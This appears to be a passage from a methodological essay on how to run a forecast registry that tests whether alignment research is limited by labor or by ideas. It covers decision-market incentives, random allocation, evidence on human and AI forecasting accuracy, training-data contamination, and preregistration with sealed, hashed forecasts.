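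The weakest design is a single project with a forecast in place of a comparison group. Suppose that forecasters expect a project to take 12 months with its present staff, the funder quadruples the staff, and the project finishes in 6 months. If the forecast was right, λ is 0.5. But if the project would have taken 8 months without the extra staff, λ is only 0.21, and if it would have taken 18, λ is 0.79. The result therefore depends as much on the forecast as on the effect of the added staff. The funder can reduce this problem by having the same people forecast several projects that get nothing extra, then correcting for their errors. But with only one expanded project, the funder still can't tell whether it was unusually easy. At most, the result can count against a forecast of the effect that was badly wrong under any plausible baseline.

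### When forecasts influence the funding

Each project has two *conditional forecasts*, one with the added compute or researchers and one without, but only one is ever scored. This does little harm if a coin flip decides which projects get the addition, but it is a serious problem if the funder uses the forecasts to choose them.

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a *decision market*, in which forecasters predict the result of each available option and the decision maker then chooses one. Each forecaster can change the current forecasts and earns money for making them more accurate. Forecasts about rejected options are not scored. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows why this can reward lying. Its example is a manager hiring one of two software developers, but the same numbers apply to a compute grant.

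Suppose a funder can quadruple the compute of either project A or project B. The current forecasts are that A would have a 60 percent chance of success and B an 80 percent chance. A new forecaster thinks the right figures are 70 and 80. The funder pays $10,000 times the reduction in squared error, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Raising A's forecast from 60 to 70 percent earns the forecaster $700 if A gets the grant and succeeds, and costs $1,300 if A gets the grant and fails. The forecaster expects to earn 0.7 × 700 − 0.3 × 1,300 = $100, but only if A gets the grant.

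If the forecaster is honest, B has the higher forecast and gets the grant. The forecaster is paid nothing, because they haven't changed B's forecast. If the forecaster instead falsely claims that B has only a 65 percent chance, A gets the grant, the forecaster expects $100, and nobody ever checks the claim about B. The funder has then chosen a project with a 70 percent chance of success over one with an 80 percent chance.

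The funder can fix this by choosing partly at random. For example, the project with the higher forecast might get the grant with probability 90 percent and the other with probability 10 percent. The funder then divides each payment by the chosen project's probability, so the payment is multiplied by ten if the less likely project is chosen.

| How the funder chooses | Expected payment for honesty (A 70%, B 80%) | Expected payment for lying (A 70%, B 65%) |
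|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast | $0 | $100 |
| The higher forecast 90% of the time, with adjusted payments | $100 | −$125 |

Under the adjusted rule, the honest forecaster has a 10 percent chance of an expected $1,000 from A, or $100 overall. Lying still earns an expected $100 for A, but it now also loses an expected $225 by making B's forecast worse. The probability of choosing each project cancels out, so the forecaster can no longer gain by influencing the choice.

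Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a payment rule can always make honesty the single best policy only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are, so the funder must choose partly at random. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the funder will certainly reject, no result can show which of them is right, so their payments can't depend on who is right.

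The chance can be small, but payments vary more as it shrinks. In the example, a forecaster who honestly raises the forecast for A gains $7,000 if A gets the grant and succeeds, and loses $13,000 if A gets it and fails, for an expected gain of $100. If A had a 1 percent chance of being chosen, the possible gain and loss would each be ten times larger. The funder's maximum possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen, Kash and colleagues also concede that it is hard to believe a manager would hire the slower developer just because a lottery selected that developer.

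The alternatives to choosing at random don't suit a registry very well. In the system described in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report simultaneously, without seeing each other's reports. Because they can't tell which option will win, the decision maker can keep them honest without a random choice, but only under technical conditions on their prior beliefs. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision maker can instead ask one expert to recommend an option and align the expert's reward with the result. That may produce a good choice, but a recommendation doesn't include an estimate of how much the compute would help.

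*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) suggests paying forecasters for predicting a signal related to the result. A funder could privately run a week-long pilot with extra compute, have forecasters predict how it went, and then fund whichever project looked better. In the paper's simulations, agents learned to decide about as well as someone who had combined all their information correctly. But forecasts of a pilot don't test anyone's claim about the full project, and pilots may be misleading about projects that still need an idea.

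The simplest solution for a registry is to allocate compute without using the forecasts. The funder chooses a pool of projects, stops accepting forecasts, and then holds a lottery with fixed odds. Ordinary scoring is enough because no forecast can change who gets the compute. The lottery also protects against an incentive that the model in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* leaves out. A project leader may gain far more from getting the grant than from any forecasting prize, and so has a reason to promise large returns to compute.

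Random allocation is also necessary because a good score for conditional forecasts is evidence about the effect of compute only if a project's prospects didn't influence whether it received compute. In the example with 100 projects, compute had no effect, but a forecaster who knew the funder's habits could correctly predict a 52 percent success rate for projects with compute and 28 percent for those without, even without knowing which projects were promising.

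### How much to add

A 10 percent addition is too small to test which side is right. The table shows how long the earlier 12-month project would take if λ were 0.8, as one side expects, and if it were 0.1, as the other expects.

| Total effort | Forecast if λ = 0.8 | Forecast if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 11.1 months | 11.9 months |
| 2 times | 6.9 months | 11.2 months |
| 4 times | 4.0 months | 10.4 months |
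| 10 times | 1.9 months | 9.5 months |

With 10 percent more effort, the forecasts differ by about three weeks. In the earlier example of steady work in 25 pieces, luck alone typically moves the finishing time of a 12-month job by about 2.4 months. Detecting a three-week difference through that much noise would take a great many projects. With twice the effort, the forecasts are more than four months apart.

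Ten times the effort would separate the forecasts further, but it would probably also change the work. Three researchers can coordinate by talking, but thirty need managers and a division of the problem into parts, and some will start new directions because the original one doesn't have enough work for everyone. With ten times the compute, a team might stop running small experiments and train a much larger model instead. If the team then succeeds, the larger model may have mattered more than the number of experiments. Doubling or quadrupling the effort is a reasonable compromise for most small teams, and they should state in the registration what the added compute or researchers are for.

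Hiring and training new people also take time. Suppose the 12-month project is pure steady work, which a fourfold team could finish in 3 months. If hiring takes 4 months, the original team does 4 months of work in that time, and the larger team finishes the other 8 in 2 months. The project takes 6 months, which gives a λ of 0.5 even though the true value is 1. If the newcomers then contribute nothing for their first 2 months, and the original staff spend half of that time training them, the project takes 7.75 months and λ appears to be 0.32. Someone who thinks the field is short of ideas could mistake this low λ for evidence of that view.

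The experimenter can avoid most of the delay by lending a project staff from the same laboratory, or by adding compute or AI agents, which are available almost at once. Otherwise, it helps to register two forecasts, one counted from the day the funder pays and the other from the day the newcomers are fully at work. The first is more useful to a funder estimating what a grant will achieve by a certain date, while the second is better evidence about whether ideas or labor limit the research.

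### When the AI models improve during the trial

Most researchers now work with AI systems that may change several times during a year-long trial. Suppose a laboratory doubles a team in January, a new model doubles each researcher's output in April, and in June the team produces twice as much per month as it did in December. A before-and-after comparison gives a λ of 1, even though the extra people contributed nothing.

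Changing the model can easily have a larger effect than adding labor. On seven programming tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared a single agent given one hour with a coordinated team whose agents had an hour each. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the single agent made the programs 1.74 times as fast on average, and the team made them 2.30 times as fast. A single agent using the stronger GPT-6 Astra made them 6.28 times as fast. On one task, four Luna agents failed to produce a working program under any of the three arrangements tested, while four Astra agents succeeded under all of them.

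AI's effect on the productivity of human researchers is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of roughly 4 times in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. They find the size of these numbers hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. If researchers' productivity can change this much, comparing this year's larger team with last year's smaller one is almost useless for measuring the effect of adding researchers.

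A concurrent comparison group solves much of the problem, because a new model then helps the teams with and without the added compute or researchers at the same time. The registration should compare their progress as a ratio. If the larger team produces 15 units a month and the smaller one 10, and a new model doubles both, the difference grows from 5 units to 10 but the ratio stays at 1.5. The ratio can still change if the model helps one group more, for example by taking over the coordination that slowed the larger team down. Researchers can check for this using the record of model changes. A trial with staggered starts should compare projects only with others in the same month.

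With agent teams, the experimenter can also fix the model version. A company may withdraw a model before the trial ends, so a model whose weights the experimenter can store is safer. The result then applies to that version, and a later model may respond differently to extra compute or extra copies. Fixing the version is harder with human researchers, who may not want to give up better tools for a year. METR has had trouble keeping a comparison group that works without AI. Letting both groups switch to a new model on the same day is more realistic.

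The remaining option is to finish before the models change much. Anthropic's agents in April needed only five days. But short trials are bad at detecting ideas that arrive by chance. In the earlier idea lottery, a team waits 9 months on average for the key idea. An ordinary team has about a 10 percent chance of finding it within one month, and a quadrupled team has about a 36 percent chance. Nearly two-thirds of the quadrupled teams would find nothing in that time, so an experimenter with only two or three of them could easily conclude that adding searchers doesn't help. For problems like this, it is better to run a longer trial with a concurrent group, and to state in the registration whether a major new model will end the trial early or both groups will switch to it and continue.

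## How well people and models predict research results

Suppose a forecaster expects a team to finish a project in 4 months if its size is quadrupled, but the larger team takes 7. The forecaster may have been wrong about whether ideas or labor limited the project. But people may also expect too much of any added resource, in which case the three-month error is little evidence about which was scarce. To distinguish these explanations, the people running a registry need to know how accurate research forecasts usually are and in which direction they tend to be wrong. Almost all of the evidence on this comes from outside alignment.

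### Tournaments

The best-known forecasting tournament, ACE, ran for four years under IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence services. It produced the idea of a *superforecaster*, which METR defines as someone who finished in the top 2 percent in one of those years or was later highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

Good Judgment, the company behind that site, also argues for letting forecasters work together. Its *Not So Fast* cites randomized trials from the company's research project in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in praising their methods, but a registry could easily let forecasters work in teams. A bigger concern is that skill at predicting world events may not carry over to predicting what a research team would achieve with four times the staff.

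### Forecasts of social science experiments

Better evidence on that comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite people to predict what their studies will find. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects have results. According to the platform, more than 4,700 people made the forecasts. In many of the questions, people predict how much a treatment, such as a cash grant or a training program, will change some outcome, which is similar to predicting how much extra staff will change a project.

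On average, the forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. For example, if three programs raise incomes by 2, 4 and 6 percent and the forecasters expect 4, 8 and 12, they have ranked the programs perfectly but overestimated each effect by a factor of two. In a thread about the paper, Vivalt advises funders to collect forecasts but to shrink the predicted effects by about half.

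If people forecast alignment projects with the same optimism, a registry that took their forecasts at face value would favor the idea-limited claim. Suppose one side puts the effort elasticity λ at 0.8 and the other at 0.1, and ordinary optimism doubles both figures. The true values would then be 0.4 and 0.05, so optimism alone would make the labor side's error eight times as large as the idea side's. Registries also tend to fill up with measurable problems, which biases them in the other direction, but the two biases may not cancel.

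DellaVigna and Vivalt also compared forecasters. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference. Perhaps outsiders can learn most of what an expert would know about a study from its description. A paid panel of regular forecasters did better than other users. Frequent users outside the panel were no more accurate, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the panel's results. People who were accurate on one study also tended to be accurate on others, so a forecaster's past record is a better reason to choose them than their specialty.

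People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate than other people. But when DellaVigna and Vivalt compared forecasts made by the same person, confidence had a weak positive relation to accuracy. For example, Ann might rate her confidence at 4 and 6 out of 10 on two questions and miss by 3 months and 2 months, while Ben rates his at 8 and 10 and misses by 6 months and 5 months. Each is more accurate when more confident, but giving extra weight to confident forecasts would favor Ben's, which are less accurate than Ann's.

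*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), a wider survey of 104 papers with forecasts of more than 3,000 outcomes, is less encouraging. It describes performance in certain tasks as weak to moderate. When forecasters had to pick the better of two policies, some ways of combining their answers beat random guessing. Their average forecasts of whether a study would replicate had a correlation of 0.47 with what happened, compared with 0.54 for prediction market prices. Results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than they differed significantly from zero, as one would expect if forecasts are too large.

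One of their examples is especially relevant to a test of added resources. Experimenters handed in supposedly lost wallets to strangers in many countries and counted how many the strangers returned. Economists predicted the return rates beforehand:

| Money in the wallet | Economists' prediction | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists exactly predicted the return rate for the fullest wallets. But they expected that putting $94 in a wallet would lower the return rate by 3 points, and the money raised it by 27. A forecaster could likewise predict exactly when an expanded alignment project would finish but badly misjudge the expansion's effect, because the forecast for the unexpanded project was wrong.

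### A trial in which everyone expected a speedup

The nearest precedent for forecasting the effect of an added resource is a randomized trial of AI tools for programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and reported the time they spent.

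The programmers expected tasks to take 24 percent less time with AI. Economists predicted a reduction of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

The experts had a detailed description of the trial, including the software projects and the programmers' experience with AI, and they could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, so misunderstanding or indifference probably doesn't explain their error. The economists and machine-learning experts had very different training, but they gave almost the same forecast and were both wrong about the direction. Adding forecasters doesn't correct a mistake that they all share. Averaging the three groups would have given about 34 percent less time, which is worse than the programmers' forecast alone.

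After the study, the programmers still thought that AI had reduced their working time by 20 percent. If the experimenters had relied on that impression instead of comparing times, the original forecast of 24 percent would have looked nearly correct. A project's staff could similarly misjudge whether the extra compute helped if asked.

The trial was small, and the slowdown had a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 39 percent. Adding AI tools for fixing bugs also differs from adding researchers to an open problem. In both cases, though, intelligent people with relevant knowledge can all expect the addition to help when it doesn't, and may not notice afterwards.

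### The follow-up

A year later, the answer had apparently changed, though it is unclear by how much. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, METR estimates that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new programmers, the estimate is 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no effect.

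METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because of which programmers and tasks were missing from the experiment. More programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the estimates are likely a lower bound on the true speedup, but calls the data very weak evidence about the speedup's size.

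A trial of added AI agents could easily have the first of these problems. If project leaders withhold the projects they expect agents to help most, the remaining projects will show a low λ, and forecasters who predicted large gains will look less accurate than they should. The registry should therefore record which eligible projects the leaders withheld, and forecasters should predict the effect only for the projects that entered the draw.

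The two experiments also illustrate how quickly a forecast about AI can go out of date. In early 2025 the programmers predicted a 24 percent reduction, which was wrong then but falls well inside the later interval for the returning programmers.

### Conditional questions about AI research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute also tried out conditional questions about AI research on 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The main question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much within two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and better algorithms, so using twice the compute with algorithms that need half as much counts as a fourfold increase. The experts' median probability was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

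METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement. But nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, whose median more than doubled. Both groups would have learned little from a high score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected AI systems to achieve it.

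These answers can't yet show whether either group forecasts well, since the main question doesn't resolve until 2029. The groups were very small, some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently, and on several questions their answers differed by orders of magnitude.

The pilot's questions also ask what forecasters would believe if they learned something, whereas a funder needs to know what will happen if it does something. Somebody might think that AI systems able to do a month of research are a sign of rapid progress to come, and still doubt that adding a hundred agents to a particular project would speed it up. The pilot shows that people can answer conditional questions about research, and that comparing their answers can identify evidence that would change their minds. A registry would have to ask what happens when agents are added to a project, and the funder would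 have to choose which projects get them in a way that doesn't depend on the forecasts.

### Forecasts of alignment results

There is very little evidence on how well anyone predicts alignment results in particular. In a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, whose first questions came due in 2022, forecasters underestimated progress on most of the AI benchmarks. Progress fell short of the forecasts only on a benchmark for robustness, roughly a model's ability to cope with inputs designed to fool it. This was also the only benchmark with much connection to safety.

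Some people in the field found this worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were advancing faster than expected and safety more slowly. We would also expect this result if forecasters were optimistic about alignment projects. But one benchmark from 2022 can't establish a pattern, and robustness of this kind is a small part of alignment. The forecasts that Kirgis and colleagues collected from their coauthors are more recent and closer to research practice, but they cover only two projects and were only partly right.

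A registry therefore can't borrow an error rate for alignment forecasts and will have to build one from its own results.

### AI models as forecasters

AI models could cheaply forecast every project in a registry, including the many that human forecasters wouldn't have time to read about. On questions about world events, they now do about as well as the best people by one measure. Superforecasters were still ahead in an earlier round of ForecastBench, a benchmark for such questions, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters.

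The institute acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because it last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and has relied on a statistical extrapolation since then. Good Judgment adds that those superforecasters worked mostly alone, with little chance to update, and that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. The point about prices matters for a registry because there is no prediction market on when a particular alignment team will finish, so a system that does well by following market prices could not use that method.

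Forecasts of experiments are a better guide. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the comparison, answered the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. By squared error, which penalizes large misses more, Astra's forecasts were about 39 percent better than that average and 47 percent better than always predicting no effect.

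The models' forecasts were also less exaggerated than those of people on the prediction platform. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the forecasts needed no shrinking, while Vivalt advised cutting human forecasts by about half. The studies were different, so the comparison is indirect. Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. The ranges contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time for five of the six models, and 65 percent of the time for the oldest, GPT-5.1.

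Another group found much worse calibration on machine-learning experiments. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek models predict how a planned change to a small machine-learning system would affect its results, and locked the forecasts before anyone saw the outcomes. In a set of 24 prediction tasks, ranges that should have contained 80 percent of the results contained only 51 percent. Adding an AI-written explanation of why the change should work made the ranges 21 percent wider, but they contained only 49 percent of the results.

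In another part of the same work, on predicting the effects of molecules, structured explanations cut the average difference between two runs of the same forecast by about 65 percent. The average error hardly changed, falling from 0.0206 to 0.0204. Someone who ran a model several times and got nearly the same answer might therefore mistake consistency for accuracy.

These results don't contradict Vivalt's, because the models, instructions and experiments all differed. But they do mean that good calibration on economics trials doesn't guarantee good calibration on alignment projects, which are probably more like machine-learning experiments.

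Models seem to predict results better when they have a record of earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) evaluates predictions on more than 2,600 experiments in training and running language models, which used over 171,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Giving a model lessons from past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. Lessons from three other training projects also reduced *selection regret* in a fourth, the loss from choosing something other than the best available experiment, by 78 percent compared with having no such experience. In tests across 13 models, adding this knowledge could improve the ranking of experiments more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer.

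### When the model has already seen the answer

A model can appear to forecast well because its training data contained the result. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming AI systems beat superforecasters tested them on questions that had already been resolved. Tests of research forecasting carry the same risk. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) builds a dataset of 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and the papers linked to them. The dataset is useful for training, but a model whose training data included those papers could pick the winning idea from memory.

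Researchers have several ways to limit the risk that a model has already seen the results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) includes a test on new, unpublished projects. Vivalt used only papers whose results appeared after a model's training data ended, turned off web access, and searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports. She also had the models flag any result they remembered. They flagged none in the sample but flagged some from papers she had already excluded, which suggests that models do remember some results and that this check can detect it. She also removed the papers that each model had predicted best, up to half of the sample, in case the model had seen them. The remaining forecasts still beat the average of the other papers.

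The safest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened, as Epoch AI points out in its description of ForecastBench. A registry does this by collecting forecasts before the work begins. But the supplied-idea comparison uses a problem that another group has already solved, so the solution might be available to a model that has web access or was trained after a draft began to circulate. If a laboratory uses its own model as the forecaster, that model may also have been exposed to internal results. Both risks are reasons to use models whose training ended before the solved project began, and to turn off their web access.

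If the added labor consists of copies of the forecasting model, the forecaster and the workers may overlook the same approaches. The forecast could then correctly predict what those agents will do without indicating whether anyone else would have found the missing idea. Using a forecasting model from another company reduces this risk.

### Who should forecast

A registry should report the forecasts of researchers from the two sides separately from those of accurate outsiders, because they serve different purposes. The researchers' forecasts are the claims being tested, so they are useful even if expertise doesn't make them more accurate. The outsiders' forecasts are a reference for what a well-informed person with no position in the dispute would have expected. The numbers in this table are suggestions for a single project.

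| Group | Number | Why include them |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who think the project is labor-limited | 5 | Their forecast is one of the two claims |
| Researchers who think it is idea-limited | 5 | Their forecast is the other |
| Outsiders with a record of accurate forecasts | 15 | Reference forecast |
| The project's leaders | 1 or 2 | They know the project best but gain from promising large returns |
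| AI models from two or more companies | 2 or 3 | A second reference that can cover every project |

There is little reason to recruit hundreds of outsiders, because averaging more forecasts doesn't remove an error that the forecasters share. Suppose that the shared error is 3 months and that individual forecasts vary around the group's average by 4 months. One person's typical error is then √(3² + 4²), or 5 months. Averaging 15 people's forecasts reduces it to about 3.2 months, and averaging 50 only to about 3.1. METR's trial suggests that the shared error can be large. Money for more forecasters would be better spent on people who have different reasons for their views, or on paying the same 15 to come back for the next project. The Social Science Prediction Platform already runs a panel on this basis, which had more than 90 academics at one stage, and its surveys typically get about 50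 responses.

The registry should choose and weight the outsiders by their accuracy on earlier questions, and it shouldn't give extra weight to people who say they are sure. A new registry has no record of accuracy, but can create one within a few weeks by asking candidates to predict the results of short experiments that are about to run anyway.

Each outsider should forecast alone, then discuss the project with the others and forecast again. The first forecasts show how much people disagreed before hearing each other's arguments, and the second should be more accurate, since teams did better than individuals in forecasting tournaments. Researchers from the two sides should also record their forecasts before any discussion, so that a persuasive colleague can't talk them out of the claim being tested.

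### What to ask them

The main question should be how long the project will take, with and without the addition. It could be worded, "How many months after January 4, 2027 will the team first submit a method that passes the hidden test?" For each case, forecasters should give a median, a low figure that they think has a 10 percent chance of being too high, and a high figure that they think has a 10 percent chance of being too low. The registry can use the ranges to check whether its forecasters are overconfident, as Ning and colleagues' models were.

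Forecasting two durations lets us separate an error about the project's difficulty from an error about the effect of adding staff. Suppose a forecaster predicts 12 months without the added staff and 4 with them, but similar projects take 18 and 6. Both durations are 50% longer than forecast, but the forecaster correctly predicted that the larger team would need a third of the time, and λ is 0.79 in both cases. The economists who predicted the return of lost wallets made the opposite mistake.

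The form should ask forecasters to type numbers instead of using sliders. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, varied how they asked people to predict the results of three studies in development economics. Most variations made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when a slider covered a wider range. A slider from 0 to 60 months might therefore produce longer estimates than one from 0 to 24, so whoever designs the form could shift the forecasts unintentionally.

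All forecasters should get the same long briefing. Vivalt found that models tended to forecast a study better when its plan was longer, although the relation varied between models and kinds of plan, and studies with longer plans may differ in other ways. The briefing should also include the project's results so far, including failed experiments, because records of past experiments helped models predict new ones and would plausibly help people too.

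Finally, the registry needs simple forecasts to compare the panel with. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgment about experiments, compares a model's prediction of the next score with two predictions that require no insight: the last score and the best score so far. For added labor, one simple forecast is that λ is zero, meaning the labor saves no time. Another is that it will save as much time as it did on average in earlier tests. If the outsiders can't beat these forecasts over a dozen projects, the registry should stop paying them and use the simple forecasts instead.

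The same dozen projects would show how far to shrink the outsiders' forecasts. Until then, the registry could publish the reference forecast both as the outsiders gave it and with λ cut in half, as Vivalt's advice for social science would suggest. If the outsiders expect a team four times as large to need 4.0 months instead of 12, halving λ would change the forecast to 6.9 months. The registry should not adjust the forecasts from the two sides, because a researcher who claims that λ is 0.8 should be tested on that value.

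## Registering the forecasts so that they cannot be changed

A forecast can test someone's view only if nobody can improve it after seeing the result. Outright forgery is probably rare, and a dated copy corrects faulty memories, but people can still decide afterwards which of several measures was the important one. The registration therefore has to settle everything that people could otherwise decide later.

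### What to write down

| What the registration contains | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each side's hypothesis about this project | A side whose forecast fails can say that it never meant its view to cover projects of this kind. |
| The resource added, with amounts and dates | A team borrows compute halfway through, and its new staff get the credit. |
| The outcome and the rule for judging it | The team reports whichever measure improved. |
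| Forecast distributions with and without the addition | Nobody can separate an error about the project's difficulty from an error about the effect of the addition. |
| The analysis | An analyst tries several calculations and keeps the one that suits a side. |
| The stopping rule | The funder ends the trial on a good day. |
| The result that each side would count against itself | Both sides claim to have won. |

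The choice of analysis can matter as much as the data. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same 27 observations by adding one term to an equation. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from machine learning, predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 shares was right almost 100 percent of the time, because very few posts do. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35 percent of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result and present it as a success.

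A stopping rule matters because results fluctuate. Suppose extra staff have no effect, and a funder checks the results after each of five equal batches of projects, using the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. If the funder stops at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly announcing an effect is about 14 percent.

This is what a registration might look like for an invented project:

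> The project is to find a training method that stops a small open model from obeying instructions hidden in web pages. The labor side claims that known methods are enough and that more agents will refine them sooner. The idea side claims that known methods will stall and that extra copies of one agent won't find a better one. We will compare one agent using one graphics processor with four agents using four, in ten runs of each kind, all starting from identical files. We will measure the hours until a method passes the hidden test, whose rules are attached. A run ends when it passes or reaches 400 hours, and a run that reaches 400 hours counts as 400. Each forecast of the median time is followed by its 10th and 90th percentiles in parentheses. Both sides forecast 100 hours (50–200) for one agent. For four agents, the labor side forecasts 33 hours (18–60) and the idea side forecasts 87 hours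 (45–180). We will divide the median time with four agents by the median time with one. A ratio above 0.7 counts against the labor side, and a ratio below 0.5 counts against the idea side.

The two sides' forecasts correspond to effort elasticities (λ) of 0.8 and 0.1. A ratio between 0.5 and 0.7 counts against neither side. If every run stalls, all 20 count as 400 hours under the 400-hour rule, and the ratio is 1. The labor side agrees beforehand that this result counts against it. Without that agreement, it could call the trial unfinished and ask for another month.

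The specimen can't show whether added agents help by doing more steady work or by giving more chances of finding a good idea. Testing that would take further runs in which the added agents are restricted to a list of known methods.

### Time stamps and sealed forecasts

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked whether psychologists had followed their preregistered plans. To decide which plans could be checked, the researchers first required each to be permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, easy to identify, and stored with a third party. Of 38 plans, they excluded four because they couldn't tell with confidence which document was the final one. In one case, the link led to an editable project page, and the frozen version contained files with the wrong study number or labeled "study X". They excluded another seven plans for lack of detail, including six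 that had no statistical analysis. A registry can avoid most of these problems by using one form and one numbered file per project, and by rejecting incomplete forms.

Forecasters can use existing preregistration sites to time-stamp their forecasts. According to Hofman and colleagues, OSF and AsPredicted both create a time-stamped document that its author can publish immediately or keep private until they choose to release it. Forecasters might never release a forecast that failed, so the registry should set a release date that they can't postpone.

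A time stamp proves that a forecast existed by a certain date, but not that the forecaster did not yet know the result. Teams of AI agents can make most of their progress within a day or two, so a forecast made on the second day of a run may be partly based on results the forecaster has already seen. The registry should stop accepting forecasts before the first run starts, and ask forecasters what early results they have seen.

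If the forecasts have to stay secret for a while, the registry can publish a *hash* of each one. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text. When the forecaster reveals the text later, anyone can run the function again and check that the strings match. The text should also include a long random code, because otherwise somebody could compute the hashes of "1 month", "2 months" and so on until one matched.

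Hashes don't stop a forecaster from sealing forecasts of 4, 7 and 10 months and revealing only the closest. The registry should therefore accept only one sealed forecast per person per project, keep a copy of each text, and open all of them on the same day. Since the hashes are already public, the registry can't alter the copies without being detected.

Keeping the forecasts secret is worth the trouble when the researchers might react to them. A team that hears that outsiders expect it to take four months may relax in the second month, while another may work weekends to prove the forecasters wrong. In both cases the forecast changes the amount of effort, which the trial is meant to measure. A forecaster's written reasons can do more damage than the number because they may reveal the idea the team is missing, as in "they will finish quickly once they think of training on the model's own answers."

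AI agents can also find public forecasts. The agents in the August experiment by Chen and colleagues did a new web search before choosing each method. If the agents have no web access, the registry could publish the forecasts immediately, as long as nobody puts them in the agents' files. Any human judges also shouldn't see the forecasts before giving their verdicts. The project's leaders will know their own forecasts, which is another reason to report those separately.

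Everything else in the registration should be public from the start, including the question, the addition and the analysis. Then outsiders can see that the project exists and notice if its result never appears.

### What preregistration has achieved elsewhere

The most encouraging evidence comes from *registered reports*, papers that a journal reviews and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but in only 44 percent of the registered reports.

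Scheel and colleagues think registered reports plausibly reduce publication bias, false positives, or both. But researchers chose the format themselves and may have preferred it for claims they already doubted, so the format may not account for the whole difference of 52 percentage points.

Ordinary preregistration, without a journal's promise to publish, has done much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. On average, 69 percent of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68 percent in the others. Effect sizes didn't differ significantly either. But the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116, and 55 percent of them included an advance calculation of the sample size needed, compared with 23 percent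 of the others.

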